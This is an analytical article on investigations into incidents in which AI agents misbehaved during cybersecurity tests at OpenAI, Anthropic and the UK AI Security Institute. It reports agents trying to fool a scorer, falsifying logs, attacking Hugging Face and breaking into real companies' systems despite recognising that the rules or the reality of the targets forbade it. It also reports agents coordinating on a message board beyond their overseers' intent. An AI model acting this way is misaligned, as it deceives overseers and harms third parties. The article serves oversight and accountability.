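Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Both sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

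The investigators took no fee, but they accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. They also admit that while editing they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by their conclusions.

Some of these limits mattered less in the end. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would make the average agent look more involved than it was. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have held back an important group of agents from that period.

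A more serious weakness is that people could not read most of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse them. Its analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they described, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analyses but could not rule them out. Their counts of the agents' goals are therefore rough.

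### Answers or the scorer?

In its report OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues give a stranger account. (Words such as "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then did.)

Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the weakness they were supposed to use could not lead to the flag. Within hours of opening the message board, they had found another way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked.

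OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to get round. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators' AI analysts classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's description is therefore more incomplete than false. OpenAI reports elsewhere that agents tried to trick the evaluator.

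The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the solutions better would help against agents that want to copy them, but not much against agents that already have the flag and want it accepted. Removing impossible tasks might help more. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another called the activity malicious and refused to join. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

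Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the agents' reasoning, which shows little wish to do damage but also shows that knowing an action was wrong rarely stopped them.

### Could anyone trust the logs?

Investigators checking whether a system met its specification usually start with its logs. Some of these agents had learned to falsify their logs, misreporting commands or their results. They did this to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign of attempts to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot, though more skilful ones might have escaped notice.

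OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. This seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, unless the graders and monitors receive a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they could not ask about the apparent conflict.

After an accident with a system like this, a builder who uses logs to show that the system behaved as designed should also have to show that it could not have altered them.

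### What training had rewarded

Only OpenAI's report offers an explanation for how the agents came to behave like this. The company reviewed its training records and found that agents had earned rewards for acting outside their permitted limits. In one exercise, an agent had to set a post on a practice website to a certain time, but the site had no function for changing it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there, and received the reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more serious.

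This points to a faulty training signal, by the earlier checks for telling a wrong specification from a misaligned goal. The agents behaved as their training had taught them, not as OpenAI intended. OpenAI's explanation is believable, partly because it reflects badly on the company. But Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate training, so neither report contains outside confirmation of the explanation. The published trends also come from parts of the training and cannot show how the model would have behaved without those rewards.

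OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own chronology makes the combination look less rare:

- On 12 May an agent left a message on the server asking other agents for a missing file.
- By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and activity on the message board.
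- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity put the server out of action. Staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July OpenAI restarted the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The May messages probably looked less ominous at the time than they do now. That is a weaker excuse for June, when staff had already identified the message board and the agents using it.

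OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the June alarm also reached people, and they let the test continue. The more relevant change is a new rule that staff should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### "Misconfigured test"

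OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

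Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and equipment around a model. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions of the company's agents "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The misconfiguration fully explains how Claude reached real systems, and it explains much of what Claude did there. The task was to break into a fictional company's network, and such exercises normally use realistic targets. Like the radar designers at Thule, Anthropic had relied on a false assumption about the surroundings, and it had passed that assumption on to Claude.

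But three models worked under the same assumption and reacted differently when they met evidence against it:

| Model | What it did | When the target began to look real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised in all four runs that the systems were real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
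| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

An open connection cannot explain why one model stopped and another continued. Anthropic suggests that the models that continued after recognising a real system assumed it was part of the exercise. However, its description of the four Opus 4.7 runs mentions this reasoning in only two, leaving the other two unexplained.

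Mythos 5 is also a hard case for the false-belief account. It wrote early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic accepts that the model's conduct fell short whatever it believed.

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped. But it warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, because each model faced a different scenario. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the scenario would require testing each model in all three scenarios.

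Calling the connection "misconfigured" also doesn't identify who should have checked it. Anthropic says both companies could have tested the internet routes beforehand and watched the runs more closely, and that it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Running models without their usual safeguards was reasonable only if the sandbox was sealed, and neither company had made sure that it was.

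### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other organisations' models, so it had no product to defend. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its tests in late July. According to AISI figures quoted by Cyber Daily, it ran the test 122 times with several models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, harmed nobody.

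According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and did not explicitly tell them what they must not do there. The only open question is therefore why the agents acted as they did. AISI lists five possible contributing factors, including the lack of explicit prohibitions and the safeguards it had disabled.

The missing prohibition plausibly contributed, and AISI could test this by repeating the runs with a clear list of forbidden actions. It is unlikely to fully explain such behaviour in general, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were breaking the rules. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". A model that merely did not know the limits would have less reason to deceive anyone.

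Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, and with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These rates measure different things. Anthropic counted cases in which Claude got into somebody's system, and by that standard AISI's failed attempts would not count. AISI's agents also all had internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's may never have found a connection. The count of 17 actions to two is also not a fair comparison of the two models without knowing how many runs each had.

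AISI's independence is also limited. It did not build the models, but it designed the test, so it had some reason to prefer explanations that put the fault in the models. It was open about its own choices, which counts in its favour.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

A plane crash announces itself, but several of these intrusions came to light only because somebody went looking:

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester discovered it | When the public heard |
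|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations affected by its own incidents on 27 July, three days after identifying them. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

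The fourth case shows how much a count of incidents depends on the search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic's first search had missed this case. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the case surfaced while the company was assembling material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and no further case of similar severity emerged.

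So the prospect of outside review led to the discovery of an incident before the reviewers had started work. The wider search is reassuring, but it again relied on a model to judge the behavior of closely related models.

Most of the delay in informing the public came before the companies discovered the incidents. The companies announced the incidents within days or weeks of learning of them, but the January intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A duty to report promptly would not have shortened that delay unless it also required companies to look for incidents.

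### Outside evaluators after the incidents

OpenAI promised to monitor the reasoning and actions of all its models that are connected to tools, and to decide in advance who can stop a test. Under the plan, OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board will review these measures. Anthropic said it would monitor its test transcripts continuously and check its contractors' environments more strictly.

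Anthropic's planned review by METR would also give outsiders more access than they had at OpenAI. METR would see all the transcripts and could run the relevant models. It could, for example, tell Opus 4.7 plainly that a company is real and off limits, and see whether it still attacks. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model from the attack because the company had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

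METR wants future investigations to go further, according to The Decoder, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the builder's repairs would remove the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Builders may reasonably worry about exposing their training methods, and OpenAI removed several details from the August report for that reason. The investigators could still describe most of what they had found, which suggests that a company can protect some secrets and still let outsiders see the evidence.

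So far this access has depended on the companies' consent. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues and chose which dates they could examine. AISI receives models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. In an American air crash investigation, by contrast, the NTSB invites the manufacturer to take part.
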